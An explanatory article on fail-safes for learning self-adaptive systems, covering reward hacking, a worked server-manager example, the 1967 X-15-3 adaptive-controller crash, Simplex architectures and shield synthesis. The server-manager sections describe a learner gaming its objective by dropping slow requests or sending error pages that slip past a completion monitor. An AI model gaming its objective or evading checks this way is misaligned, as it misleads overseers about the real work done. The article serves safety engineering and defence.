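# Fail-safes for undesired optimisations learned by self-adaptive systems

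## What a fail-safe for a learning system is meant to do

A self-adaptive system is a computer system that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own behaviour or structure while it runs. For example, a cloud service may start more servers when traffic rises. Some of these systems also learn by trying changes and keeping those that improve an objective. The objective is a measured quantity that engineers have chosen for the system to raise or lower. Each change kept for this reason is a learned optimisation. Most learned optimisations are welcome, and they are the reason for building a learning system. An undesired learned optimisation improves the objective but defeats what the engineers wanted the objective to achieve.

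Engineers guard against such changes with fail-safes, mechanisms that detect unacceptable behaviour or conditions and move the system to a fallback, such as a simpler controller, an earlier version or a resting state. A fail-safe often enforces a safety constraint, a condition that must hold regardless of the system's objective, such as a temperature limit. The textbook chapter *Safety*, on software with machine-learned parts, borrows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a pressure tank full of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas above a set pressure makes the tank safer even with thin walls, and it works whatever caused the pressure to rise. For a learning system, engineers must first decide what to measure in place of pressure, which is much harder.

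### The feedback loop

Most designs for self-adaptive systems share one architecture, which *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2019) describes before adding learning to it. One part of the system does the work, and a second part, the adaptation logic, changes the first. The adaptation logic repeatedly monitors the system and its environment, analyses the data to decide whether a change is needed, plans the change and executes it. All four activities use a shared store of knowledge about the system, its environment and the effect of each possible change. Engineers call this design MAPE-K, short for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge.

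In a classic self-adaptive system, developers specify in advance when and how the system should adapt. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a web application that has to answer within 500 milliseconds. A developer guesses that search is expensive and writes a rule: above 1,000 simultaneous users, switch search off. If the guess is wrong, a system with online learning observes that responses are still too slow and tries other combinations of features until one is fast enough. In the example, the sixth combination works. It keeps search on, cuts data logging to the minimum and leaves recommendations off. The first five attempts fail on the live system and affect real users. The order in which the system tries combinations matters because even ten optional features that combine freely give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. The paper proposes a way of ordering them that reached good rules 7.2% faster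 on average.

Before the system goes live, a reviewer can read the rule about 1,000 users, but not the rules the system will learn at runtime. For those, the reviewer can check in advance only the objective, the set of permitted changes and the safeguards.

Metzger and colleagues also define an adaptation rule as effective if, after the change, the system meets its requirements in the situation that triggered the change. Only the written requirements count, and the 500-millisecond limit does not cover recommendations, so a configuration without them counts as a complete success. This is harmless here because the developers had marked recommendations as optional, but it does harm when the system gives up something that everyone took for granted and nobody wrote down.

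### Faults, ineffective adaptations and undesired optimisations

A fault is a defect in the system as built, such as a timer that reports seconds where the software expects milliseconds. Testing the component can reveal this fault. *SaCS* (Hauge, 2014), a doctoral thesis on safety designs for control systems, uses the standard chain in which a latent fault appears as an error, and errors that spread to the whole system cause a failure.

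Metzger and colleagues call an adaptation ineffective if it has no effect, only part of the intended effect, or a bad effect. This can happen without any defect. For example, adding web servers won't improve response times if the database is the bottleneck. Because the failure shows up in the objective, a learning system can then abandon the change without help.

When a system learns an undesired optimisation, every component works as built and the objective improves. Learning fixes ineffective adaptations, but it causes this problem, and a more thorough search makes it more likely. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower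 the true reward, meaning what the designer cared about. The text adds that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed score from an environment with too few constraints, where the score is reasonable but a bug or an omission lets the program bypass the task. Engineers usually repair a flawed score by rewriting it. For a loose environment, they fix the bug or enforce the rule they had left implicit. The same text acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, because the score and the environment together specify the task.

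A fail-safe for a learning system is meant to handle the dangers missed by hazard analysis, the systematic listing of dangerous conditions and their causes. The same people usually write both the list and the fail-safe. The chapter *Safety* treats a bad objective as a problem of getting requirements right, and it expects ordinary hazard analysis to handle most practical cases. That is probably correct for many products. But the chapter also concedes that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list, and that learning algorithms are often very good at finding loopholes their designers did not anticipate.

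### A server manager that drops slow requests

In a hypothetical example, a program called a server manager decides how a web service handles incoming requests. Its objective is to minimise the mean response time of completed requests. Out of 1,000 requests, 900 take 100 milliseconds and 100 take 2,000 milliseconds, so the mean is (900 × 100 + 100 × 2,000) / 1,000 = 290 milliseconds.

The manager may drop requests, because dropping some is a sensible way to survive an overload. Suppose it learns to drop the slow ones. The mean then covers only the 900 fast requests and falls to 100 milliseconds. By its objective, the manager has cut response time by almost two-thirds, but one user in ten gets no answer.

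The engineers respond with a fail-safe: if fewer than 95% of requests complete, a fixed rule takes over and serves everything in order of arrival. This still permits 50 drops. With 50 slow requests gone, 950 complete, and the mean is (900 × 100 + 50 × 2,000) / 950 = 200 milliseconds. The fail-safe has limited the trick without removing it, and the manager now sits exactly at the edge of what the fail-safe allows. In general, with d slow requests dropped, the mean is (290,000 − 2,000d) / (1,000 − d), which gives:

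| Completion that the fail-safe demands | Drops still permitted | Best mean through dropping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 100 ms |
| 95% | 50 | 200 ms |
| 99% | 10 | 273 ms |
| 100% | 0 | 290 ms |

Demanding 100% closes this loophole, but it also takes away the protection against overload for which the engineers allowed dropping in the first place.

The objective alone doesn't distinguish the trick from good work. If the manager instead found a way to serve the slow requests in 1,100 milliseconds, every user would get an answer and the mean would again be 200 milliseconds. Only the completion count differs between the two cases, and it can be misleading too. If the manager learns to answer each slow request with an error page in 10 milliseconds, and the monitor counts any reply as a completion, then completion stays at 100%, the mean is 91 milliseconds, and the fail-safe doesn't trigger.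 Its designers had considered missing replies but not worthless ones. An error page that counts as a completion is an unforeseen circumstance, a runtime condition that the designers of a system or its fail-safe left out of their models, tests or rules.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a small simulated world on the same plan, with a known gap between the score and the real goal, so that researchers can measure exactly how a constraint affects that gap. Outside such set-ups, people mostly discover the gap after training or deployment, as the paper notes of the catalogued cases.

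### Where a safeguard can sit

Engineers can safeguard a learning system by limiting what it can learn, checking each change before the system adopts it, or limiting the states in which the learning part has control.

Limiting what the system can learn is the most common advice for safety-relevant machines. Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 3* (2022), an introduction from a German research institute, recommends that engineers define modes in advance, for instance several path-planning methods for a robot, each with its own maximum speed and minimum distance. The system then chooses among the modes but can't invent new ones, and engineers can rule out inconsistent configurations beforehand. For the server manager, this would mean removing its ability to drop requests, or allowing it only above a certain load. However, individually harmless actions can still cause harm in combination.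 One practitioner in a survey by Danny Weyns and colleagues, discussed below, had seen sequences of acceptable automatic actions end in outages worse than the original problem.

A fail-safe can check every learned change before the system adopts it. The server manager's new policy would first run on recorded traffic, and a reviewer or a program would compare its results with the current policy's, including how many users got a usable answer. Hauge and Stølen (2011), in *Towards Patterns for Handling Safety Critical Adaptive Control Software*, require each pass through the adaptation loop to turn a system that meets a stated precondition into one that meets a postcondition strong enough to guarantee safety. In practice the checks are tests, which are weaker than a guarantee. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) checked new rules one at a time as software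 agents added them, and found that this did not control the degradation of the accumulated rule set. Waiting for the checks also made runs take about 1.7 to 7 times as long.

Limiting the states in which the learner has control leaves the learning alone and restricts its reach. Hauge and Stølen describe a design that does this, under the name Trusted Backup. A learning controller and a conventional one run in parallel, with a monitor and a switch. The switch gives control to the learning controller only while the monitor detects no anomaly in its behaviour and the machine is in a state where that controller can do no harm. Otherwise the conventional controller has it. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, describes a relative of this design for aircraft. The untrusted controller works inside an envelope that a certified controller protects, and a monitor tracks a Lyapunov function,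 a mathematical measure of how far the system is from settling into a stable condition. When the value reaches a limit, the certified controller takes over. (A shield does something similar for single actions: it checks each one that a learning agent proposes and replaces those it judges unsafe.)

All of this assumes that engineers can draw the boundary in advance. They draw it for the system's operating domain, which is the set of conditions for which they designed the system and its safeguards, and it may be wrong outside that domain. Rushby's slides give the example of a damaged aircraft whose certified controller was designed for an undamaged one. He concludes that engineers would then have to verify the adaptive controller itself, which the envelope had let them avoid.

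### Detection, decision and fallback

Wherever it sits, a fail-safe has to notice a problem, decide that the problem warrants action, and have something better to switch to.

Detection requires a measurement that the learner isn't already optimising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging the real task metrics separately from the training reward. For the server manager, those might be the share of users who get a usable page or the number who press reload. *On misbehaviour and fault tolerance in machine learning systems* lists common precautions that include monitoring the inputs and their distribution, and setting business rules on acceptable outputs. Input monitoring can reveal that conditions have changed, but it would miss the dropped requests because the traffic is normal.

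A decision needs a threshold, a period over which to measure, and someone or something with the authority to act. If the server's monitor measures completion over one second, a brief network fault will set off the fail-safe. If it measures over a day, the manager can drop every slow request during the busiest hour and bring the average back up at night. A human decision-maker can consider causes that no threshold covers, but needs time and must be watching the system.

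The fallback needs the most preparation. *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement* (2026) defines rollback, the replacement of a changed version with an earlier one, by three things that must exist beforehand: a validated earlier state, a corrective action that restores it, and a time limit for doing so. The procedure must also verify that every dependent part has returned. Even then, according to the paper, recovery logic can show that a platform responds late but cannot make it respond in time.

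A fallback must be safe in the state the learner leaves behind at the moment of switching, and its past safety doesn't guarantee that. For example, a valve that vents flammable gas is a good fallback unless something nearby is burning. In the server example, the users whose requests vanished have been reloading the page, so the fixed rule that worked well last week takes over with a backlog of slow requests and may be unable to handle it. Trusted Backup deals with part of this problem by keeping the conventional controller running all along, so that it doesn't have to start from scratch. The boundary must also leave room to recover. If the switch happens only when the machine reaches its physical limit, the conventional controller takes over too late to recover. Doing nothing can also be a fallback, though it suits a batch job much better than an aircraft.

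### What practitioners report

*Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) provides the largest direct evidence of how much of this companies do. Its survey ran between November 2020 and July 2022 and drew 184 valid responses from 355 invited practitioners. Of these respondents, 100 had worked with self-adaptive systems, and 91 explained in their own words how they make sure that they can trust them. Their answers contained 152 mentions of techniques, sometimes several per person. Extensive testing came up 58 times, runtime monitoring and alerting 27 times, and human supervision 22 times. Only three mentions concerned mitigation strategies such as automatic rollback, and another three concerned verification, which has been a major interest of academic research.

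The low count shows that few respondents thought of rollback when asked about trust, not that 3% of such systems can roll back. The question offered extensive testing and human supervision as examples, which probably raised the counts for both, and people who answer an open question leave out things they do. One respondent, answering a different question, described scripts that redeploy the previous version whenever a new one fails.

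The sample is also limited, because the researchers invited people through their own networks, which they acknowledge may have favoured practitioners inclined towards self-adaptation. Such a survey can show that a practice exists and what experienced engineers think of first, but not how common the practice is across an industry. Most of the systems weren't learners in the sense used here. The most common type of adaptation was automatic scaling, and learning made up 12 of the 73 mentions of ways to analyse a running system. Still, one respondent described their system's automation as "fully-automated till first incident", and 52 of the 100 said they faced risks at least sometimes.

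Later studies ask neighbouring questions of smaller groups. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) had 34 respondents on runtime safeguards. Watching whether variables stay within range was the most frequent method of monitoring, at 29%, while 16% went to checking that commanded actions had achieved their intended result, which is the check more likely to expose a trick like the server manager's. When something went wrong, notifying a human operator led with 30%, and handing over control followed with 20%. (Respondents could choose several options, yet the percentages for handling violations add up to nearly 100, so they look like shares of answers and not of people.)

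Two interview studies from 2026 also found that people have a central role in oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents, programs that carry out coding tasks with some autonomy. These developers set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), interviewees agreed almost unanimously that a human who approves the system's decisions is the current default, and many expected a shift towards humans who only supervise. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to withdraw the human step by step as confidence in the system grows. The safety of that plan depends on the basis for the confidence, because a server manager with a steady mean response time of 200 milliseconds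 and 95% completion would look ready for less supervision even if it had reached those figures through an undesired optimisation.

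## The X-15 crash of 1967 and its self-adjusting flight controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, some high enough to count as spaceflights. North American Aviation built three. The third, the X-15-3, had a Minneapolis-Honeywell flight controller, the MH-96, that adjusted itself in flight. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 went into a spin, recovered and then broke apart, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), a review for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

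The MH-96 tuned one number, the gain, for each of the aircraft's three axes (pitch, roll and yaw), and was not machine learning in today's sense. It kept no record of what had worked and did not try out alternatives, so it could not learn an undesired optimisation like the server manager's. The case is therefore relevant only to the fail-safe half of the problem.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

When the pilot moved the stick, a simple circuit calculated how fast the aircraft should pitch or roll, and gyroscopes measured how fast it actually did. The controller multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly, so a high gain meant a strong correction for a small error.

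The right gain depends on airspeed and air density. At high speed in dense air, a small deflection of the tail turns the aircraft hard, but near the top of an X-15 flight it does almost nothing. If the surfaces lose four-fifths of their effect, the gain has to be five times as high to get the same response. Engineers can measure airspeed and altitude and look up a suitable gain. In the other two X-15s, the pilot selected the gain. The MH-96 was meant to replace both methods by finding the highest gain that the aircraft would tolerate at each moment.

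Too high a gain makes the control loop unstable. The control surface overshoots, the correction overshoots in the other direction, and the aircraft starts to shake. The critical gain is the gain at which this begins. Thompson and Welsh describe in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* how the MH-96 stayed close to it. A filter passed only oscillations near the natural frequency of the loop that moved the surfaces, where instability would first appear. A rectifier converted these into a steady voltage proportional to their size. The system compared this voltage with a fixed reference, and small motors changed the gain until the two matched.

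Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), reconstructed the rule from published descriptions. In simplified notation it is

y = |F(u)| − k

where u is the controller's output, F is the filter, the vertical bars stand for rectification, and k is the largest oscillation that the engineers would accept. If y is negative, the gain goes up. If y is positive, the gain comes down. With k set at 1, for example, a filtered oscillation of 0.4 gives y = −0.6 and the gain rises, while an oscillation of 1.5 gives y = 0.5 and it falls.

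This one comparison served as both optimiser and safeguard, raising the gain to improve performance and stopping it from rising too far. A false reading of the oscillation therefore affected both functions, and the rule had no second measurement to check it against.

The reading could be wrong in either direction. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all contain some motion at the filtered frequency, which made the gain look too high, so the system lowered it unnecessarily. Large, slow signals pushed the electronics to their limits, where they could not pass on a small oscillation added to the larger signal. The system then detected no oscillation and kept raising the gain while the loop went unstable. According to Thompson and Welsh, the oscillation would grow until the surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators could drive them, and then sustain itself as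 a limit cycle.

The MH-96 had other fail-safes. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes duplicate electronic channels, monitors that disconnected failed parts, and an interlock between the two gain computers that prevented excessive gain if one of their circuits failed. These fail-safes worked well against broken components. In 65 flights, only two persistent failures affected performance, and technicians found another eight that no pilot had noticed. However, the fail-safes responded to component failures, and a limit cycle caused by masked signals does not involve one.

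### Warnings from earlier flights

NASA found that the MH-96 controller brought the largest improvement during re-entry, when the air thickens quickly and the right gain changes fastest. It damped out the aircraft's swings before the heavy deceleration began, which the fixed-gain X-15s usually failed to do. Pilots rated the two kinds of system about equally in most other phases of flight. The gain was away from its critical value most of the time, usually without the pilot noticing.

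Two problems that mattered in the crash had appeared before it. During development, a sharp movement of the stick at high altitude could lower the gain so far that the reaction controls switched off. These small rockets turned the aircraft where the air was too thin for the tail to work. The engineers dealt with the cause they had found by filtering out the pilot's large, slow inputs and changing the switching logic to tolerate brief dips in gain.

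The second warning came on 13 January 1965, when the X-15-3 became uncontrollable in pitch and roll at more than five times the speed of sound. The research pilot Milton Thompson recounts the incident in *Flight Research* (Thompson, 2000), a draft from about 1974 that NASA published much later. The aircraft had been in a steady 4 g turn or pull (four times the force of gravity), trimmed so that the pilot did not need to touch the stick. With nothing to bring it down, the gain drifted to its maximum. When the pilot finally moved the stick, the tail surfaces began swinging 10 degrees each way. Eventually the gain fell and the motion stopped.

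Engineers at first could not reproduce this on the ground simulator. One reason was that the simulator's electronics were noisier than the aircraft's, and the noise kept the gain from sticking at its maximum. When they held it there manually, they found that the pilot could correct the problem by turning the gain down. The programme went on flying the system unmodified, so after 1965 the safeguard against a known instability was the pilot, who had to recognise it and reduce the gain. Thompson writes that Adams knew about both the problem and the remedy.

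### The flight of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a later slide presentation by Barshi, Statler and Orr, who co-wrote the Engineering and Safety Center review, gives a timeline of the flight. A B-52 released the X-15-3 at 45,000 feet at 10:30:07, for a planned climb to about 250,000 feet. One minute later, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing, which put noise into the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes.

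According to Thompson and Welsh, the noise repeatedly drove the controller's gain below the critical value and slowed its return. At lower altitudes this would hardly have mattered, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the designers also used the gain to decide when the reaction control rockets were needed. A high gain normally meant thin air, so the system switched the rockets on when the average gain reached 90% and off again when it fell to 60%, to save fuel. Because the noise held the gain down, the rockets stayed off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere. Adams had no light or gauge to show that they were off. When he had a manoeuvre to perform, they had usually just come back on, so the aircraft responded.

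At 10:31:28 Adams reported warning lights for his flight computer and instruments. He then rocked the wings for one of the experiments and rolled further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. About half a minute later he reported that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers, the parts of the system that suppress unwanted motion, and re-engaged them within about five seconds. Ground control told him several times that his heading was good.

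Just after the top of the climb, Adams began using a separate stick on his left that controlled the rockets directly. He had his main attitude instrument in a special mode for a precision task, which changed what its needles meant. He apparently misread it and steered the nose further from the flight path. The automatic rockets would have resisted this turn if they had been on. By the time the aircraft had descended through 240,000 feet, it was flying sideways, and at 10:34:01 he reported that he was in a spin.

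During the spin, another fail-safe wrongly disconnected the yaw gyroscope. The circuit was meant to detect a broken gyroscope, and it tripped when the aircraft turned faster than 20 degrees per second. The gyroscope was working, and the aircraft really was turning that fast. Again, nothing in the cockpit showed the pilot that the yaw damper had stopped working.

The X-15-3 came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving. The gain, previously too low, was now too high. Adams's large control inputs and the violent rotation had masked the signals that normally lowered it, and all the gains had reached their maximum. They stayed too high as the aircraft descended into thicker air, where it needed lower gains. At 10:34:37 the tail surfaces went into a limit cycle, moving at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, so Adams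 lost effective control of both. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up.

### Why the fallbacks did not help

Adams had several fallbacks for different failures. For the rockets, he could have overridden the automatic switching or moved to the left-hand stick earlier, but he first had to know that the rockets were off. *X-15 Flight Request*, a planning sheet for the mission, specifies "Adaptive" for the MH-96 and "Auto" for the reaction controls, the settings in which the gain determined whether the rockets fired. The left-hand stick worked when he did use it, but he was misreading the attitude instrument, so he used direct control to make the wrong correction.

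The MH-96 also had a fixed-gain fallback. Engineers had added channels with a constant gain, high enough to fly the aircraft in an emergency and low enough to be stable in dense air. This resembled the Trusted Backup design, in which the conventional controller runs all the time, but the MH-96's fixed channels ran alongside the adaptive ones, with no switch to replace one with the other. NASA explains that the designers wanted to avoid the unreliability and the jolt of switching. The fixed channels therefore provided a minimum gain if the adaptive part failed low, but they could not lower an adaptive gain that went too high.

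That left Adams two manual remedies in the final dive: turning the gain down and disengaging the MH-96. Barshi and colleagues say procedure required him to disengage the MH-96 when he took the left-hand stick, and that he evidently forgot. They think disengaging it then would probably have prevented the limit cycle. When the limit cycle began, he had seventeen seconds to respond, in an inverted dive with severe shaking and no indication of which system was at fault. A remedy that engineers had found on a simulator, when they knew what they were looking for, was a poor fail-safe under those conditions.

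### Controller, pilot, instruments or wiring

Early explanations focused heavily on the pilot. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* recounts that the accident board recommended screening future X-15 pilots for susceptibility to vertigo and giving ground control a heading display. Bill Dana, who flew the last X-15 mission, wrote in a history published by NASA (2015) that electrical trouble made the instruments unreliable and may have disoriented Adams.

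Barshi and colleagues are more sceptical about disorientation, having found no evidence that it degraded Adams's flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. In their account, the arcing started the accident, and the underlying cause was management's failure to require environmental tests of experimental equipment before installation. Nobody had classed the wingtip probe as critical to flight. They identify the proximate cause as the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to alert Adams to control problems and bad data. Ground controllers had seen their telemetry turn erratic a minute after launch, and one had noticed unusual tail movements and reported a control problem. The presentation concludes that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if they had aborted it then.

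It lists the MH-96's known tendency to limit cycles as only a contributing factor in how Adams got into trouble, but concludes that the structural loads from those oscillations destroyed the aircraft. The companion paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), also emphasises interactions, with electrical, control and instrument failures shaping the pilot's decisions.

The controller seems not to have started the accident, but to have been a necessary part of it twice. It first turned electrical noise into a loss of the rockets, and later kept the pilot from flying the aircraft out of its dive after the spin had ended. Thompson and Welsh came to a similar view within a year of the crash. They wrote that "the system functioned as designed". They did not blame the adaptive concept alone, but they did not absolve it either, since its whole purpose was to keep working under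 real conditions.

### Rebuilding the crash in simulation

Forty years later, Dydek and colleagues asked what would have happened with a modern adaptive controller. They simulated the X-15 and the MH-96, with a simple automatic controller in place of the pilot to hold the planned speed and altitude. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the simulation.

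The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, stayed about 15 degrees off for a while as the real one had, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a rapid roll, which the paper equates with the spin. The gain also showed limit-cycle behaviour. Unlike in the real flight, the wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive, and the aircraft never recovered from the spin, probably because Adams had used recovery techniques outside the model's scope. The simulation ran until the aircraft hit the ground, although according to the paper the model may no longer have been accurate by then.

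The replacement controller added an adaptive layer to a conventional controller with gains calculated in advance for ten points along the planned flight. The adaptive layer adjusted several parameters at once to make the aircraft follow a reference model, a mathematical description of how it should behave. When a control surface reached the end of its travel, the controller calculated how much of the error came from that limit and adapted only to the rest. The adaptation rule also kept the parameters within a fixed bound. With the same 80% loss, this controller completed the flight with almost its normal accuracy, though the surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits.

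From this the paper concludes that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller. The simulation is too limited to support that conclusion. It covers one trajectory and one assumed fault. The flight records that Thompson and Welsh published show noise lowering the gain and switching off the rockets, but no sign that a tail surface had lost most of its power. The simulated aircraft's only inputs are the engine, the two tail surfaces and the rudder. Because it has no reaction controls, the model can't reproduce how the noise reached the pilot, and the simulated pilot never misreads an instrument. The paper limits how far the surfaces can move but mentions no limit on how fast, although the speed limit sustained the real oscillation.

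The test also suited the new controller, whose design equations include a term for this kind of lost effectiveness. A stability proof covers only the uncertainties written into it, and the trouble on the X-15-3 came from elsewhere. The result does show that, in simulation, a controller that measures more of the aircraft's motion and accounts for the limits of its surfaces can survive damage that defeats the MH-96 rule. Such a controller would plausibly also have coped better with the noise, because it doesn't set its gain by detecting oscillation. Testing this would require a simulation that injects the noise, includes the rockets and their switching logic, and limits the speed of the surfaces. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), the later journal version, is more careful in its abstract, which describes how events "might have led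 to" the crash.

Thompson and Welsh had proposed simpler remedies. Faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented this loss of control. An electric stick might have prevented it too, by removing the mechanical linkage that let the pilot overload the electronics. They also doubted that the aircraft needed adaptive control, since the fixed-gain X-15s had flown satisfactorily beyond Mach 6.

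### Later controllers with limits on adaptation

NASA returned to adaptive flight control with tighter limits. In the 2000s it flew a modified F-15 in which a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights, added corrections to a conventional controller's commands. Software limited the size of these corrections. In flights with one tail surface deliberately frozen to imitate a failure, the network generally improved the pitch response. In roll, though, the aircraft tended to oscillate as the pilot tried to correct it. The limits had not removed this risk, but the pilot could switch back to the aircraft's standard controls.

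The adaptive control of the Space Launch System, NASA's large Moon rocket, is closer to the MH-96. Engineers calculate a gain in advance for each stage of the ascent, and the adaptive part multiplies it by a factor limited to between about one-half and about two. The factor rises when the rocket tracks its intended motion poorly, falls when there is oscillation in a chosen frequency band, and otherwise drifts back to one. A lecture notice from ACGSC, an aerospace control committee, lists Jeb Orr as both technical lead of the 2014 X-15 assessment and the rocket's flight control specialist.

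The MH-96 also had a maximum gain, but it was fixed for the whole flight. It was high enough for near-vacuum, which made it far too high for a dive through thickening air. The rocket's limit changes with the planned gain. Even if the oscillation detector fails completely, the gain can rise only to twice the planned value, and engineers can check before launch whether the rocket stays stable at that level. In 2013 NASA tested the algorithm on an F/A-18 jet programmed to respond like the rocket. The algorithm made little adjustment when the simulated rocket behaved as predicted, and it reduced the gain to suppress a structural vibration that the engineers had deliberately provoked.

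## Shields around reinforcement-learning agents

The adaptive part of the Space Launch System's controller changes one factor, within limits that engineers can test before launch. A reinforcement-learning agent can change nearly everything about how it acts, and nobody can test every policy it might learn. Engineers therefore often leave the learning process unchanged and put a shield between the agent and the machine.

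At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training changes the policy to increase the agent's objective, the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent learns what an action is worth by trying it, so an unprotected agent usually has to crash before it learns to avoid crashing. Crashes in a simulator do no physical damage, but an agent that learns on a real machine needs protection during training too.

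### A verified controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture combines an untrusted controller, a verified controller and a rule for switching between them. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) traces the architecture to a 1996 report from Carnegie Mellon University. Simplex works much like Hauge and Stølen's Trusted Backup, with the learning agent as the untrusted controller. The verified controller is usually less efficient at the task than the untrusted one.

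Engineers define the set of states from which some sequence of actions can still keep the machine safe, so that the verified controller can recover when it takes over. The switching rule predicts the state that the agent's action would lead to. If that state is in the set, the action is carried out. Otherwise, the verified controller takes over.

Engineers can work out this set beforehand and write it down as inequalities, or let the shield test each action by simulation. Hamilton and colleagues did the latter for a pendulum that had to stay within one radian of upright. Their shield simulated the agent's next action and then up to 100 steps of the backup controller. If the pendulum left its range anywhere in the simulation, the backup took over at once. Either method needs a model of how the machine moves, and the backup is verified only for the conditions in that model. (On a real road,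 a driverless car may also carry out its fallback perfectly and find that it was the wrong one for the situation.)

Scheerer (2023), in *Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components*, points out that many methods detect a neural network's likely errors but don't include a way to respond to them. Simplex provides one. Scheerer also counts self-adaptive systems among the safeguards, since a system that reconfigures itself can protect an unreliable component inside it.

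### Computing the permitted actions

Shield synthesis computes the permitted actions from a description of what must never happen, whereas a Simplex design needs a backup controller that someone has already built. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates shield synthesis with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out and, when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent's objective is to save energy.

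The method starts from two finite-state machines. One tracks whether the safety constraint still holds and how long ago the valve moved. The other, called the abstraction, is a coarse model of the environment that lists every way the water level could change. The abstraction doesn't need to include probabilities or the heater's energy use.

An algorithm combines the two into a game between the surroundings and the controller. For the tank, this game has 602 states. In each round, the surroundings make any move that the abstraction allows, and then the controller chooses an action. The controller loses if the constraint ever fails. To find the states from which the controller can always avoid losing, the algorithm starts with all states that satisfy the constraint. It then removes every state in which the surroundings can make a move after which no controller action keeps the game in the set.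 Removing one state can mean that another must also be removed, so the algorithm repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, W.

The shield follows directly from W:

permitted(g, l) = {a : next(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where g is the current state of the game, l is the latest observation and a is an action. For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres per second can add 6 litres, which takes 93 to 99 but 94 to 100. At the other end, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since three seconds without inflow can remove 3.

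A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or wait for the agent's choice and replace it only if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds enforce the constraint, always leave at least one action available, and block only actions that they could not safely allow given the abstraction. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent learns, which is especially useful when nobody can inspect the policy.

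The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If the tank does something the model had ruled out, the game moves to what the paper calls a "paradise state", where the controller has won permanently. The shield then permits every action, because they all lead back to W. This makes sense in the proof, since the controller can't be required to behave correctly in a world outside the model. But an engineer who builds such a shield should connect that state to an alarm and a separate fallback, because it's the only place where the shield can detect that its model was wrong.

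### Braking on ice

Suppose a vehicle travels towards an obstacle at 20 m/s, and its shield is designed on the assumption that the vehicle can always brake at 8 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, so the vehicle needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The shield lets the agent get that close to the obstacle before forcing the brakes on.

On ice the vehicle can brake at only 2 m/s², so it would need 100 metres to stop. The shield still starts braking at 25 metres, so the vehicle reaches the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 2 × 25) = √300, or about 17 m/s. The shield has worked as designed but has reduced the impact speed by only about 3 m/s.

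Smaller errors can also cause collisions. If the shield assumes a deceleration of A but the vehicle achieves only a, a vehicle that starts braking at the shield's boundary at speed v hits the obstacle at v√(1 − a/A). Because of the square root, a 1% shortfall in deceleration gives an impact at 10% of the initial speed, or 2 m/s for a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s.

| Actual braking | Impact speed if braking starts at 25 m | Impact speed if braking starts at 50 m |
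| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 m/s² | stops | stops |
| 7 m/s² | 7.1 m/s | stops |
| 6 m/s² | 10.0 m/s | stops |
| 4 m/s² | 14.1 m/s | stops |
| 2 m/s² | 17.3 m/s | 14.1 m/s |

A driver with no reason to get close would rarely be as near as 25 metres. Suppose such a driver starts braking at distances spread evenly between 25 and 125 metres. On a damp road, where the vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 33 metres to stop, so roughly 8% of approaches end in a collision.

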